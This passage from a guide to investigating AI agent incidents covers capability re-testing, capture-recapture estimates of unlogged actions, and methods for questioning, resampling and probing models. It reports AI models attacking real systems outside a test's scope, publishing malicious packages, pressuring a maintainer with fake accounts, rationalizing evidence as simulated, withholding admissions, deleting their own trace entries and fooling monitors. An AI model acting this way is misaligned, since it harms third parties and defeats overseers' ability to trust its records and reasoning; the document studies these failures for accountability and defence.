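5. Record the time and tokens each attempt used, and read the transcripts of both successes and failures.

If the dispute is about a group of agents, the test needs a group with the same means of communication. The agents should not be able to read accounts of the incident, because a published description of the exploit could make a hard problem easy. A newer model whose training data includes those accounts poses the same risk.

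One genuine success shows that the model could have done it, but not that it did so on the day. Failures only lower the upper bound on the model's success rate, and lowering it gets expensive. AISI's attempts with a limit of 50 million tokens cost about $10 on average, so 300 would cost $3,000. At GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost on Zero Energy, 300 attempts would cost about $50,000, and the 3,000 needed to lower the bound to 0.1% would cost about $500,000. Learning why the agent acted requires a different kind of re-run.

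If the developer has withdrawn the model, as OpenAI did with its prototype, the best option is for the developer to restore it for a supervised test. If that isn't possible, investigators can search the model's other transcripts for the disputed skill. If the same version passed a similar bot check without help in another run, that is stronger evidence against the claim of inability than any test of a substitute model.

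Tests of related models are weaker evidence. A newer model's failure at a task does not show that its predecessor would have failed too, because AISI found that newer models did worse than their predecessors on roughly 10% to 30% of tasks, depending on the set of tests. Success by an older and generally weaker model makes it more likely that the missing model could have done the step, but does not prove it.

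### The argument from inability

Developers use capability ceilings before an incident as part of a *safety case*, a structured argument that an AI system is safe in a particular setting. In November 2024, AISI published a template for arguing that a system cannot carry out dangerous cyberattacks. The developer chooses tasks that a model would need to be able to do to cause the harm, then shows that the model fails them even with good tools and a serious attempt to get its best performance.

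An investigator has good reason to treat a failed capability test as evidence of what a model could not have done. Testers remove the model's safeguards, give it a large token budget and choose targets without defenders. A model that still fails by a wide margin would probably also fail in an ordinary deployment, with fewer tokens and more obstacles. This argument is convincing for weak models. In 2024 the best models could barely complete beginner-level cyber tasks, so the idea that one had taken over a company network unaided would have deserved very little weight.

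The argument gets weaker when the agent might have taken a route that the testers did not consider. A model that can't break into a server may still get in if the server's password is in a public dataset. The argument also gets weaker as the number of runs grows. If a model succeeds once in 10,000 runs, almost any affordable test will find no successes, but 20,000 runs will produce two on average. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents when the Hugging Face attack began.

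Before release, a developer may accept a 1% chance that a model can do something. After an incident, someone or something has already done it, so an investigator has to compare explanations that may all have seemed unlikely beforehand. If the agent explanation had a 1% chance and the only alternative had a 0.1% chance, the agent explanation is ten times as likely.

Even before release, developers can no longer rely on the argument that their most capable models are unable to carry out advanced cyberattacks. OpenAI's "Critical" threshold covers models that can, without human help, develop working attacks on previously unknown flaws in many hardened systems, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets. While preparing to release GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI wrote that it "cannot rule out" that the model had reached this level. It gave GPT-6.2 Astra the rating at launch in November,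 and AISI said that its results on Zero Energy supported the rating for both models. If an agent running either model is suspected of breaking into a hardened network, anyone arguing that it did not will need evidence about its access, the time it had or its logs.

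## Estimating the actions that no log recorded

Limits on an agent's access, time and skill show what it could have done, but not how many of its actions went unrecorded. Investigators can sometimes estimate that number from the surviving records. The simplest tool is a counter that numbers the actions in order. If a log contains entries 1 to 30 and 35 to 50, four entries are missing.

### Counting the gaps

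Many systems already number their records, but investigators need to know how the numbering works before they interpret a gap. According to the systemd manual page *sd_journal_get_seqnum(3)*, the Linux system journal numbers its entries in order, starting from 1. *Signed Syslog Messages* (Kelsey, 2010) describes a standard for signed system logs in which the message numbers restart at 1 after a reboot. A machine meant to collect only some of the messages may be unable to detect gaps, because a missing message might have been meant for another collector.

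Record numbers can also have a gap when no record is missing. In the database PostgreSQL, an operation that fails after taking a number from a sequence doesn't give it back, so the sequence skips that number.

Losses at the end of a log are harder to notice because they leave no gap. If entries 41 to 50 disappear, the log ends at 40. *A New Approach to Secure Logging* (Ma and Tsudik) points out that an intruder can use this to delete the newest entries unnoticed, even from some logs protected by hash chains. The trusted server that checks such a log won't detect the deletion without the expected number of the last entry.

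A counter also misses any action that bypasses it. The helpdesk company's harness could number every tool call and still miss a command that a leftover script ran later. If several programs act without a shared counter, investigators need another method.

### Capture-recapture

Biologists often estimate how many animals live in a place without seeing them all. In 1896 C. G. Johannes Petersen used a method of this kind for plaice, a flatfish. Suppose a biologist catches 10 turtles in a lake, marks them and lets them go. A week later she catches 15 turtles, and five of them are marked. If a third of all the turtles in the lake are marked, as in the second catch, the lake has about 30.

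This method is called capture-recapture. To apply it to an agent, investigators use two logs in place of the two catches and treat an action in both logs like a marked turtle caught again. Suppose that for some other night the helpdesk company has telemetry, which is a stream of activity records that software sends to a central collector, as well as the end state:

| | In the end state | Not in the end state |
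|---|---|---|
| **In telemetry** | 180 | 60 |
| **Not in telemetry** | 24 | Unknown |

The end state shows 180 of the 240 actions in telemetry, or 75%. If it also shows 75% of the actions that telemetry missed, the 24 in the table are part of a group of 32, and eight actions are in neither record. The general formula is:

*unseen actions = (only in log A × only in log B) ÷ in both logs*

Here that is 60 × 24 ÷ 180 = 8. The two records contain 264 different actions, so the estimated total is 272.

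The formula assumes that the agent's actions all fall within the period covered, that neither log contains duplicates, and that the two logs miss actions independently of each other. It also assumes that actions are matched between the logs without error. *Models of linkage error for capture-recapture estimation without clerical reviews* (Dasylva, Goussanou and Nambeu, 2024) explains that missed matches raise the estimate by making the logs look less complete than they are, while false matches lower it by making them look more complete. In the example, missing 18 of the 180 true matches would raise the estimated total from 272 to 302. Wrongly matching 12 pairs of different actions would lower it to 255, which is fewer than the 264 actions the logs contain.

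### A test with real losses

In *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded*, Theodoro (2026) tested the method on AI agents in five pre-registered studies, setting the criteria for success before making the runs. Theodoro knew of no earlier work that had used the method to count actions missing from an agent's logs. The main criterion required the estimate's 95% confidence interval, a range that should contain the true count 95% of the time, to contain it at least 90% of the time.

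The fifth study is the most realistic because the loss of records from its logs was not simulated. Theodoro first recorded two models, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and GLM-5.3, working through queues of tickets. Two programs then replayed 24 of these sessions at a time. One program sent its tool calls through a gateway, the other sent them straight to the tools, and the two programs shared no counter. A separate ledger recorded every action, which gave the true count, but the estimation methods could not use it.

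Three witness logs covered the actions. Two were telemetry logs, one from the programs that made the calls and one from the systems that received them. Each reached the collector through its own relay, a program that forwards records. During each run of about two minutes, Theodoro shut down both relays together for 15 to 45 seconds, and the logs lost many records from that time. The third was the end state, including sent mail. It missed different actions, because later tickets overwrote or undid some earlier work. Theodoro had chosen the tasks so that the end state would not show about two fifths of the actions.

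Each run contained between 316 and 353 actions, and on average 6.8% of them appeared in no log. The estimate came from combining the two telemetry logs into one list and comparing that list with the end state. Typically, the estimate was about four actions off the true count and its interval was 32 actions wide.

The interval contained the true count in 269 of 277 runs, or 97%. In seven of the other eight, its upper end was one to five actions too low. Theodoro had planned 300 runs but set 23 aside for technical faults, such as calls made late. Most faults happened around when the laptop running the test went to sleep, or while it was on battery. If all 23 count as failures, the result is 269 of 300, or just under 90%, and the study no longer shows that the method met its target. Counting them all as failures is probably too harsh, because 20 of the 23 runs left full records, and the interval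 contained the true count in 19 of those.

The estimate needed the end state. The interval computed from the two telemetry logs alone contained the true count in just 10 of the 277 runs. The same outage had affected both logs, so they recorded nearly the same actions and missed the same 56 or so per run. The estimate from these logs alone made up for fewer than two of the missing actions.

Theodoro also tried counting gaps in the request numbers, with an allowance for losses at the end. The resulting interval contained the true count in 34 of the 277 runs. The comparison is a little unfair to gap counting, which did not use the end state.

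### How the estimate fails without warning

In the first four studies, live agents worked on tickets about customer orders or computer infrastructure. The witness logs were the harness's transcript, a gateway log and the end state. These logs were complete, so Theodoro simulated losses by deleting records at random and checked how often the interval contained the true count, repeating this thousands of times in some tests.

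| Problem | Intervals containing the true count | Without the problem |
|---|---|---|
| Inexact matching, customer tickets | 89.3% | 94.8% |
| Inexact matching, infrastructure tickets | 40.1% | 94.6% |
| Scripts whose actions no log listed separately | 75.9% | 94.6% |
| Logs that lost all of a script's entries together | 46.9% | 95.2% |
| Losses 20% more frequent for actions the end state could not show | 18.7% | 95.2% |
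| Losses in blocks of 12 actions | 55.9% | 95.2% |

Theodoro ran the tests in the last two rows after the registered studies, to find out what would break the method.

Inexact matching here means matching records by effect, which can merge two identical changes to an order into one. With customer tickets, the method passed at first, with 94%, but fell below the target when Theodoro repeated the test with 30 new sets of random losses. Matching by identifier helps only if the identifiers are reliable. The interval contained the true count only 9% of the time when Theodoro duplicated one line in 20 in all three logs, and never when one line in 20 was forged.

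For the tests with scripts, Theodoro gave the agent a batch tool that could run many operations in one call. The agent used it for 86% of its 1,283 actions. The transcript and the gateway log each recorded a script as a single call, so most actions had no entry of their own in either log. The intervals around the estimated count were more than eight times as wide as usual, which might have alerted someone who knew the usual width. A second model sent 97% of its actions through the tool. For that model, the intervals averaged 4,781 actions wide, and only a fifth contained the true count.

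Adding one record per scripted action solved this problem, but only if the logs lost those records independently. If a log lost all the records from a script at once, the estimate failed again.

Losses that depend on the type of action are the most dangerous because they barely widen the intervals. In the helpdesk example, if the end state showed only half of the actions that telemetry missed instead of 75%, 24 actions would be unseen instead of eight, but the three known numbers in the table would be the same. In Theodoro's simulations, increasing these losses eventually made the intervals wide enough to contain the true count again. When the losses were 80% more frequent, 91% of intervals contained it, but they were about 1,900 actions wide.

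When an outage removes a run of neighboring records, the data contain less information than the same number of independent records would. Theodoro partly corrected for this by widening the interval according to how much the results varied between sessions. This raised the success rate for customer tickets to 95%, but made the intervals two and a half to three times as wide. The fifth study used the same correction, but fewer than half of its intervals contained the true count when all three logs had a bad session at the same time.

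A counter may be a better choice than capture-recapture if it covers every action. When simulated losses removed records one at a time, the counter was about as reliable as capture-recapture, and its interval was a third narrower. It also worked well when losses were more frequent for actions the end state could not show. But when 5% of actions bypassed the gateway, the counter's interval contained the true count only 0.2% of the time, compared with 93% for capture-recapture. When losses came in blocks, the counter's interval never contained the true count.

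### Six conditions to check in advance

Investigators can't tell from the estimate alone whether it is wrong, so they have to judge from the system's design whether to trust it. Theodoro lists six conditions and recommends asking which programs start actions, what routes the actions can take, how each log reaches its destination, and which records the logs could lose together. The table applies these questions to each condition.

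| Condition | What a reviewer can check |
|---|---|
| No counter of all actions is available | Whether a gateway or receiving system numbers every action. If a trustworthy one does, its last number is the answer |
| Investigators can match records exactly | Whether the harness or other software gives each call an identifier that the model cannot change, and which logs keep it |
| At least two logs list every action separately on every route, and no log loses a batch as a unit | How many entries each log gains when someone runs a script with a known number of operations, and whether one fault could remove them all |
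| One log is of a different kind from the others | Whether a single failure could remove the same action from every log |
| That log shows the actions the others lost as often as it shows the rest | Whether an outage would mostly affect one type of action or one part of a session |
| The interval allows for losses in blocks | Whether a relay could lose many records at once, and how the interval accounts for that |

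Theodoro also wrote a small program that reads a description of a system's logs and checks part of this list, such as whether all the logs on a route arrive the same way. The program cannot detect false statements in the description or routes missing from it.

The fifth condition is the hardest to check. In the fifth study, the end state showed 44% of the actions from the first fifth of a session but 81% of those from the last fifth, presumably because work on later tickets had less time to undo them. The sessions started at different times, so each outage affected a mixture of early and late actions. Across all runs, the end state showed 59.6% of the actions that both telemetry logs had lost and 60.4% of the others. These averages are reassuring but don't show that the condition held in every run.

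A single agent's session would have no such mixture. The estimate would probably be too low if an outage hit only the start of the session, and too high if it hit only the end. The gap in the helpdesk transcript is a single block from one agent, so the method would be a poor choice even if the company had a second list of actions for the gap. The investigators have no such list. The provider's bill and the firewall's count give only totals, which the investigators cannot match action by action.

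The Hugging Face case has more records, but it also doesn't meet several of the conditions. Investigators could compare Hugging Face's list of about 17,600 actions with OpenAI's transcripts. But the transcripts don't list the commands that the agents' control program ran, and some transcripts contain falsified tool calls. An estimate from that comparison could be far too high or far too low.

### How far to trust the results

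All this evidence comes from one author, and the test with real losses used one rig with one kind of outage in its main condition. The runs also shared sessions, because each drew its 24 from one of three pools of 72. If the same sessions tended to cause errors, the 277 runs would provide less evidence than 277 independent ones. Theodoro's best estimate is that they are equivalent to about 95 independent runs, which is still enough to meet the target. But the estimate is imprecise, and they could be equivalent to as few as 37, which is too few.

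None of the studies included an agent that was good at hiding its actions. In one test, Theodoro told the agent how its actions would be counted and asked it to make the count too low. The agent had one session to try, and the instructions did not say that the batch tool could do this. No agent found a new way to make the count too low. In the fifth study, nothing deliberately deleted or changed records.

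An agent that hides particular actions breaks the assumption that the end state shows lost actions as often as recorded ones. Suppose the helpdesk agent took 20 more actions, deleted their telemetry and then restored everything it had changed. The table would still contain 180, 60 and 24, so the estimate would still be eight unseen actions, although the true number would be 28. The estimate would be the same if the agent had hidden 2,000 actions. This concern is realistic because agents in an experiment that Theodoro cites deleted entries from their own traces, sometimes without being asked.

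Even a correct count of the missing actions cannot establish or rule out any particular one. Eight unseen actions could all be routine ticket updates, or one of them could have sent out the customer database. The estimate is useful for deciding how much effort to put into finding more logs, but investigators should be careful with an estimate of zero. The formula gives zero whenever the end state contains nothing that telemetry missed, however many actions are missing from both.

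### A range when the logs may depend on each other

If investigators cannot defend the assumption that the logs are independent, they can say how strong they think the dependence could be and calculate a range. They measure it with an *odds ratio*:

*odds ratio = (in both logs × unseen) ÷ (only in log A × only in log B)*

An odds ratio of 1 means that the logs are independent. A higher value means that an action in one log is more likely to be in the other, so the logs tend to miss the same actions. Rearranging the formula shows that the number of unseen actions is the earlier estimate multiplied by the odds ratio. For the helpdesk example:

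| Assumed odds ratio | Unseen actions | Total |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4 | 268 |
| 1 | 8 | 272 |
| 2 | 16 | 280 |
| 3.5 | 28 | 292 |
| 10 | 80 | 344 |

Investigators who think the odds ratio is between 1 and 2 would report 272 to 280 actions, with a wider range to allow for chance. If the agent had hidden 20 actions, the odds ratio would be 3.5 and that range would be too low.

Investigators cannot tell from the logs alone which odds ratio is right. Two logs give three of the four numbers in the table, and any value for the fourth is consistent with them. A third log helps them compare pairs of logs, but the number of actions missing from all three is still unknown.

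*Partial identification and dependence-robust confidence intervals for capture-recapture surveys* (Sun, Van Baelen and colleagues, 2020) used this approach to estimate how many people in Brussels inject drugs. The lists came from a field survey, two treatment centers (combined into one list) and a crisis shelter, and contained 306 different people in total. Standard models that used all three lists gave estimates from 370 to 880, depending on which lists the researchers assumed to be independent. Using only the field survey and shelter lists gave an impossible estimate of 272, fewer than the 306 people already listed. People on one of those two lists were evidently more likely to be on the other.

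The researchers therefore assumed that the odds ratio for each pair of lists was at least 1 and tried several upper limits:

| Highest odds ratio allowed | 95% interval for the number of people |
|---|---|
| 3 | 429–561 |
| 5 | 434–784 |
| 10 | 436–1,310 |

The lower end hardly moves, while the upper end more than doubles. Sun and colleagues recommend that researchers report results for several limits and explain which one they prefer and why. In an agent investigation, investigators would have to justify their choice from the design of the logs, such as whether they share a relay.

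Theodoro tried a similar range on the 277 runs of the fifth study. With odds ratios between 1 and 1.5, the interval contained the true count in 271 runs and was about 40 actions wide on average. Raising the upper limit to 2 increased the average width to 57 actions, but the interval still contained the true count in only 271 runs. Theodoro chose these limits after seeing the results, and they reflect relay outages, so they may be much too low for an agent that deletes its own records.

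If the agent could have removed the same actions from both logs, investigators can't use the logs alone to set an upper limit on how many actions it took. They would need other evidence, such as the time available, the provider's bill or the traffic through the firewall. From the logs in the example, they could report only that the agent took at least 264 actions, provided the surviving entries are genuine and correctly matched.

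## Questioning and re-running the model

When logs are incomplete, investigators may still be able to question the model about the incident or re-run it from some point in the transcript, but neither method recovers a missing record. A language model remembers nothing of a run beyond the text in its context. If the helpdesk investigators load the transcript into a fresh copy of the model and ask what the agent did between 02:10 and 02:50, the copy can only guess, because the transcript is missing that period. The original agent may not be able to fill the gap either. METR notes that a container reset that wiped the end of a transcript would also have returned the agent's memory to an earlier state.

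The model is more useful for working out why an agent acted. Investigators have four ways to get evidence from it:

| Method | What it assumes | What it bears on |
|---|---|---|
| Read the written reasoning | The model wrote down what drove its actions, and did so honestly | Why, though it can also mention actions to look for in other logs |
| Stop a copy of the transcript partway and ask a question | The model can explain its actions, and the wording doesn't produce the answer | Why |
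| Resample: run the model many times from a chosen point, often after editing the text | The edits and the simulated tools are realistic enough for the model to behave as it did in the incident | Why, and how likely an action was |
| Read the activations, the numbers inside the model as it processes text | The tools that translate those numbers into words do so correctly | Why |

### Four incidents at Anthropic

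In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents it had found by scanning its own transcripts. All four happened in hacking exercises in which a Claude model had to retrieve a hidden piece of data, the "flag", from a fictional target. The prompts wrongly said that the model had no internet access, and none specified which systems were in scope.

| Model | What it did | How the run ended |
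|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious package on PyPI, the public store of Python software. Fifteen outside machines installed it, and the model used credentials leaked by one of them to enter a security company's database | The session timed out while the model was preparing another package |
| Claude Opus 4.7 (four runs) | Attacked a real company with almost the same name as its fictional target and, in the run Anthropic studied most closely, downloaded user records and deleted an account | The company's system stopped responding |
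| An internal research model | Lost its target when the test shut the machine down, then scanned nearby addresses and broke into an unrelated system | The model recognized a real company and stopped |
| An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Accidentally made its target unreachable, tried eight times to abort the task, and broke into a third party's machine | The model used up its token budget |

Anthropic reported results from all four methods for Mythos 5 and the internal research model, and from all but the activations for Opus 4.7. It examined the Opus 4.6 case only briefly.

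### How Anthropic's reading changed

On July 30, a week after starting its review, Anthropic had written that the models attacked real systems because they believed the systems were part of a simulation. It called the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". The main evidence was that Mythos 5 kept describing the internet as simulated in its written reasoning.

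In September, Anthropic withdrew that reading. It said it had been in a hurry to disclose the incidents and should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based only on what Claude said they were. It now thought the models had read the evidence in a biased way and pursued their tasks recklessly.

If a transcript contains the sentence "this is a simulation", we know that the model wrote it, but not whether the model would have acted differently without that belief. Nobody had tested that in July. The UK's AISI was more careful about the incident in its own tests. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reported in August that AISI's researchers were not yet sure when the agent had understood that its actions were real.

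### What the written reasoning left out

Anthropic first checked whether Mythos 5 could recognize the real internet. It showed separate copies of the model each tool output from the incident, one at a time, and asked whether the output came from a real or a simulated system. The copies judged 79% of the outputs to be real. During the incident, the model's reasoning had clearly labeled such evidence as real only three times, or about 1% of the time. It had treated 72% as part of the simulation and had not addressed the question for the rest.

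This comparison exaggerates the bias somewhat. The copies had to answer a direct question, while the original model could ignore that question. They also saw the outputs without the earlier context, which included the false statement that there was no internet access. That statement might excuse a few early mistakes, but it hardly excuses those made after hundreds of actions, including a search for cryptocurrency to pay for a phone number.

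The reasoning also contains a passage that counts against the July reading. At action 81, Mythos 5 wrote that PyPI's bot protection "smells like the REAL internet". At the next step it wrote that uploading the package to the real PyPI would be a real attack and not acceptable, then decided that it was probably in a simulation. If the transcript is genuine, it establishes that the model considered the harm before publishing the package, though the model may have sincerely believed there would be none.

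In other runs the reasoning doesn't mention harm at all. AISI later re-ran its own incident with several models and published the results in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026). Depending on the model, 11% to 57% of the runs that continued the attack contained explicit reasoning about harm to real people or systems. An investigator who finds no such reasoning can't tell from the text whether the model never considered the harm or considered it without writing it down.

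Some of the reasons models do write down are bad. Mythos 5 often inferred that a software project's maintainer was an AI agent because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant. A human who uses such an assistant would have the same file. Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 kinds of clearly invalid justification, and all of them supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, whereas random mistakes should sometimes have supported the opposite conclusion.

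### Asking the model questions

Anthropic also stopped the Mythos 5 transcript at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. Around action 70, shortly after the model committed to uploading the package, about 88% of its answers acknowledged that they might. The figure fell to about 15% by action 250 and was close to zero when the model published the package, around action 1,400. It then jumped to about 40% after a *compaction*, in which a summary replaces the older part of the text to save space. An investigator who asked at only one point could have reported almost any of these figures as the model's view.

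When Anthropic described the question as a private note that the operators would not read, the share of answers admitting possible harm rose from 13% to 27%. This suggests that the model was withholding some admissions from human readers, but it may also have taken the promise of privacy as a hint that there was something to admit. Even with that promise, almost three quarters of the answers admitted nothing.

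When Mythos 5 admitted some chance of harm, Anthropic asked why it was carrying on. The model stopped or limited its actions in only 7% of these cases. In 56%, it took back the admission and said that its environment was certainly simulated. At least one of those two contradictory answers must be wrong, but the contradiction doesn't show which.

Follow-up questions can also lead a model to confess. Opus 4.7 first said in 75% of its answers that it was authorized to access the real company's system. Anthropic then asked who had granted the authorization, whether it covered a real company's live system, and what the model should do if it could not name a grant. In every answer, the model conceded that it did not have permission. When asked a question that laid out the accusation in detail, the internal research model admitted at least some bias every time. Investigators should therefore ask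 at several points and in several wordings, including some that invite the opposite answer, and publish the questions along with the answers.

### Changing the evidence and running the model again

Resampling does not depend on the model's account of itself. Anthropic cut the Mythos 5 transcript just before the model committed to the upload, added signs that the internet was real, such as genuine certificate details, and generated many continuations. The share in which the model wrote that its target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it acted outside its sandbox stayed at about 45%.

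A blunter edit did work. When one line in a tool's output stated that the host was live on the public internet and not a replica, the model never uploaded the package by its original route, though in 22% of continuations it looked for a simulated place to upload it.

In another test, Anthropic inserted a reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope. The model never stopped in runs without the reminder.

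| Model turns between the reminder and the next action | Re-runs in which the model stopped |
|---|---|
| 0 | 90% |
| 1 | 55% |
| 2 | 45% |
| 3 | 40% |

The model's own recent activity apparently outweighed the instruction within a few turns. A rule's presence in a transcript is therefore weak evidence that the agent was still following it later.

These results leave two explanations of Mythos 5's behavior. It may have sincerely believed the internet was a simulation and misread the evidence because it was already committed to a plan. The blunt statement supports this, since a model that didn't care whether its targets were real would have had no reason to stop. Or the model may have been looking for an excuse to continue. The certificate test supports that, because the model acknowledged the stronger evidence and carried on at the same rate. Anthropic found no evidence that the model was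 explicitly aware of being misleading, though the company's researchers sometimes disagreed about what it means for a model to hold a belief.

Resampling can also support a model's stated reason for acting, as it did for Opus 4.7. The model wrote in its reasoning that the company was real but part of the exercise. If that was its actual reason, more evidence that the company was real should change nothing, while evidence that the attack was unauthorized should stop it. The model acted against the company in about 69% of unedited re-runs and 67% of those with a business registration record added. With a notice forbidding access, the rate fell to 23%, mostly from reading pages and data, and with a firm note from the operator it fell to zero.

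### Comparing words and actions in the AISI incident

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 acted beyond the test's intended scope in nine of AISI's 43 runs with the model. In the worst case, described in UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026), the model submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting the code.

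Järviniemi and colleagues had the harness write a summary of the run just before the model submitted the code. They added as many as 16 pieces of information to the summary, suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person unconnected with the test. They let the model continue from each version for up to 50 turns with simulated tools, and separately asked it about the maintainer and the scope of the test.

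After about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered that the attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. But it continued the attack in every re-run, even with all 16 additions. When the researchers also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it still attacked in 3 of 25 re-runs. Six of the seven models they tested often attacked in situations where, if asked, they said that attacking would cause real harm.

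The size of this gap depends on the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, they found a clear gap in just three models. Still, the experiment shows why a model's sensible answer in an interview is poor evidence of how it behaved during a task.

A re-run can also mislead if the model notices that it is in one. The researchers left GPT-6 Astra out of this part of the study because it recognized the simulation too often. Opus 5.5 never attacked, but it also remarked more often that someone might be testing its alignment, which may partly explain the result. Good behavior under those conditions is weak evidence about a run in which the model had no such suspicion.

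### Reading activations

Anthropic used two tools to examine Mythos 5's activations. One produces a short plain-language description of what a set of activations seems to represent, and the other measures how closely they resemble those that usually come before a given word. Mythos 5's reasoning described its environment as simulated at 234 actions. At 44 of these (19%), the plain-language descriptions indicated that something was real, although the surrounding text did not.

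This could mean that the model had doubts it did not write down. But the description tool sometimes produces false descriptions, and one such as "building a justification for continuing" may only reflect an argument the model is writing out. Anthropic treats these results as weak support for its other findings and trusts the written reasoning and the answers to questions more, because researchers have more experience interpreting them. That seems right for now. The method also requires access to the model's internals, which few investigators will have.

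None of the four methods explains how a model acquired a tendency. To investigate this, Anthropic compared Mythos 5 with a version trained on more exercises that reward accepting failure when a task is impossible. Biased reasoning averaged about 2.8 in that version and 4.1 in Mythos 5, on a scale from 1 to 10 where higher is worse. Anthropic concluded that dropping some of these exercises from Mythos 5's training had probably contributed to the biased reasoning, but it found no single root cause.

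### Why a re-run is not a replay

A model normally picks its tokens partly at random, so the same input can lead to different text. If the model issues a different command, the tools return different output, and both become part of the input for everything that follows. Even if the model had a 99% chance of making the same choice at each of the 1,881 actions in the Mythos 5 transcript, the chance of repeating the whole run would be about one in 160 million. The outside world also changes. PyPI removed the malicious package within an hour, and Anthropic had to use a Claude model to make up the tool outputs in its longer re-runs.

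Resampling a model from a point in the log estimates how often it would act the same way again. The internal research model stopped its attack after recognizing a real company, but when Anthropic re-ran it from that point for up to ten actions, it stopped in only 5.5% of the attempts. This suggests that the original stop may have been lucky. In July, Anthropic had noted that only this model, the newest of the three, stopped on its own, but had cautioned against drawing conclusions from three isolated incidents. If each stretch of ten actions had an independent 5.5% chance of a stop, the model would have had a 90% chance of stopping within 400 actions. If the chances were closely linked, it might never have stopped. Anthropic does not know which is closer to the truth.

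Suppose investigators in the helpdesk case resample 200 times from the last entry before 02:10, and the agent opens the customer database in ten of the continuations. They can use that 5% instead of a guess about how plausible this step was before the other evidence came in. To compare the histories, they still need a similar estimate for the outsider. If a trustworthy database log shows that the agent opened the database, the log outweighs any number of re-runs in which it doesn't.

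The rate also depends on where the re-run starts. A re-run from the middle of an attack includes everything the model has already done, which may cause some of its misbehavior. Starting from the beginning avoids this but requires a complete imitation of the original setting. Anthropic built one for the hacking exercises, and Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of its runs there. The automated tester was trying to provoke such actions, so the figure is probably higher than it would be in a fixed environment.

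### When exact replay is possible

To replay a model exactly, investigators need its weights, the complete input at every step, the sampling settings and the random seed, a number that determines the apparently random choices. They also need the recorded tool outputs to feed back in at the same points. The computation must also come out identically, which it often does not on a busy server, because the server processes many requests together and small rounding differences can change which token the model picks. Customers of a hosted model can rarely meet these conditions.

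A replay that reproduces the recorded text word for word is strong evidence that nobody has altered the model's part of the transcript. It does not show that the commands ran or that the tools' outputs were genuine. If the text differs, the transcript may be false, or the replay may not have met one of the conditions.

Scripts are easier to replay than models. If the helpdesk investigators find an export script that the agent left behind, they can run it on an isolated copy of the database as it stood that night and compare the output with the published file. This works if the script does not depend on the time, random numbers or responses from outside systems. Unlike an interview with the model, it gives direct evidence about what the agent did.

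### When the model is unavailable

The METR and Redwood investigators could not question or re-run the research prototype behind most of the Hugging Face attack, because OpenAI had withdrawn it. Their account of its motives therefore depends on its written reasoning and messages. They could not, for example, remove the agents' worry about the scorer from a transcript and re-run the model to see whether the attack still went ahead.

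A related model is a poor substitute for the model that acted. Anthropic ran several of its models from the same decision points in the incident transcripts. On the next turn of the Mythos 5 transcript, Opus 5 never went ahead, but Mythos 5 did about three quarters of the time. In the internal research model's transcript, Opus 5 went ahead almost every time. Someone using Opus 5 as a stand-in would have badly misjudged Mythos 5 and been about right on the research model, and could not have known which result to trust.

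METR's use of GPT-5.6 Sol as a reader is open to objection because the model had taken part in the attack. METR could not rule out that the model lied in its analysis, and worried that reading about agents colluding might encourage it to collude too. METR noticed no lies but found serious mistakes. One analysis agent overlooked a large amount of data, and another made up differences between two sets of transcripts.

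A second opinion from the same model did not help much. When an attacking agent proposed a malicious code change under a harmless description, the first analysis agent did not make clear that this was deceptive. METR asked a second analysis agent to review the case, and it replied that the first might have made the behavior sound too worrying, since other agents on the message board had approved it.

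METR's defense is that people could not have read so much text in six days. That justifies using a model to find passages, but not relying on its judgment of them. Investigators can have a model from another developer repeat the search and plant transcripts with known answers to measure how much each reader misses.

They can also hide the reasoning from the reader. When Anthropic ran one of its monitoring systems on the Mythos 5 transcript, the system flagged only about 1% of the actions, because the model's reasoning led it to treat the environment as simulated. With the reasoning removed, it flagged about 50%. But the same system would probably have missed the internal research model's attack if that model had not described the harm in its reasoning. So it is worth having the reader review the actions alone first, then again with the reasoning.

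## Stating findings, including that nothing else was found

Most people who rely on an investigation's findings never see the logs. A customer, a regulator or a court can judge a finding only if its wording shows which records support it and which assumptions, if false, could overturn it.

### Three findings from the helpdesk case

A clear finding gives the verdict, the exact action, the grounds and the conditions. The helpdesk investigators could write:

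| Verdict | Finding | Grounds | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Established | Someone had copied customer records by 02:32 | The file on the public website contains them | The records match the company's database, and the website's clock is right to within a minute |
| Possible | The agent published the file | It had web access and enough time, and it is the publisher in two of the four histories that fit | An outsider could also have published it. The website's record of the uploader might settle the question |
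| Ruled out | The backup run logged at 02:40 supplied the file | On the corrected clocks, the run started at least three minutes after the file appeared | The backup server's clock shifted by no more than two minutes before the check, and nobody edited the log |

The first finding uses the word "someone" because no record identifies who copied the data. The second mentions the outsider because readers might otherwise take the finding as an accusation. The third rules out only one run of the backup job, so the investigators should add that the previous night's backup remains a possible source.

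Small differences in wording can change what a finding claims. In its September assessment, Anthropic wrote that "Claude also never attempted to conceal evidence of its actions". Elsewhere in the post, it said it had found no evidence of attempts to evade oversight. The second statement is easier to defend because it only describes the result of a search. Supporting the first would require showing that any attempt at concealment would have left a trace.

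METR was more careful about whether agents had deliberately triggered container resets to erase recent entries from their transcripts. It was relatively confident that none had succeeded by July 13, because the agents had a long history of failed attempts. But it noted that a successful reset could have erased its own evidence, and it could not rule out success after that date.

### Two ways to express certainty

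In 2002 Eoghan Casey, a researcher in digital forensics, proposed a seven-level scale of certainty for digital evidence:

| Level | State of the evidence | Label |
|---|---|---|
| C0 | It contradicts known facts | Incorrect |
| C1 | It is highly questionable | Highly uncertain |
| C2 | It comes from one source without protection against tampering | Somewhat uncertain |
| C3 | Its sources are harder to tamper with, but there is too little of it or it has unexplained inconsistencies | Possible |
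| C4 | It has protection against tampering, or several independent unprotected sources agree | Probable |
| C5 | Several independent, protected sources agree, with small remaining uncertainties such as lost data | Almost certain |
| C6 | It is tamper-proof and beyond question | Certain |

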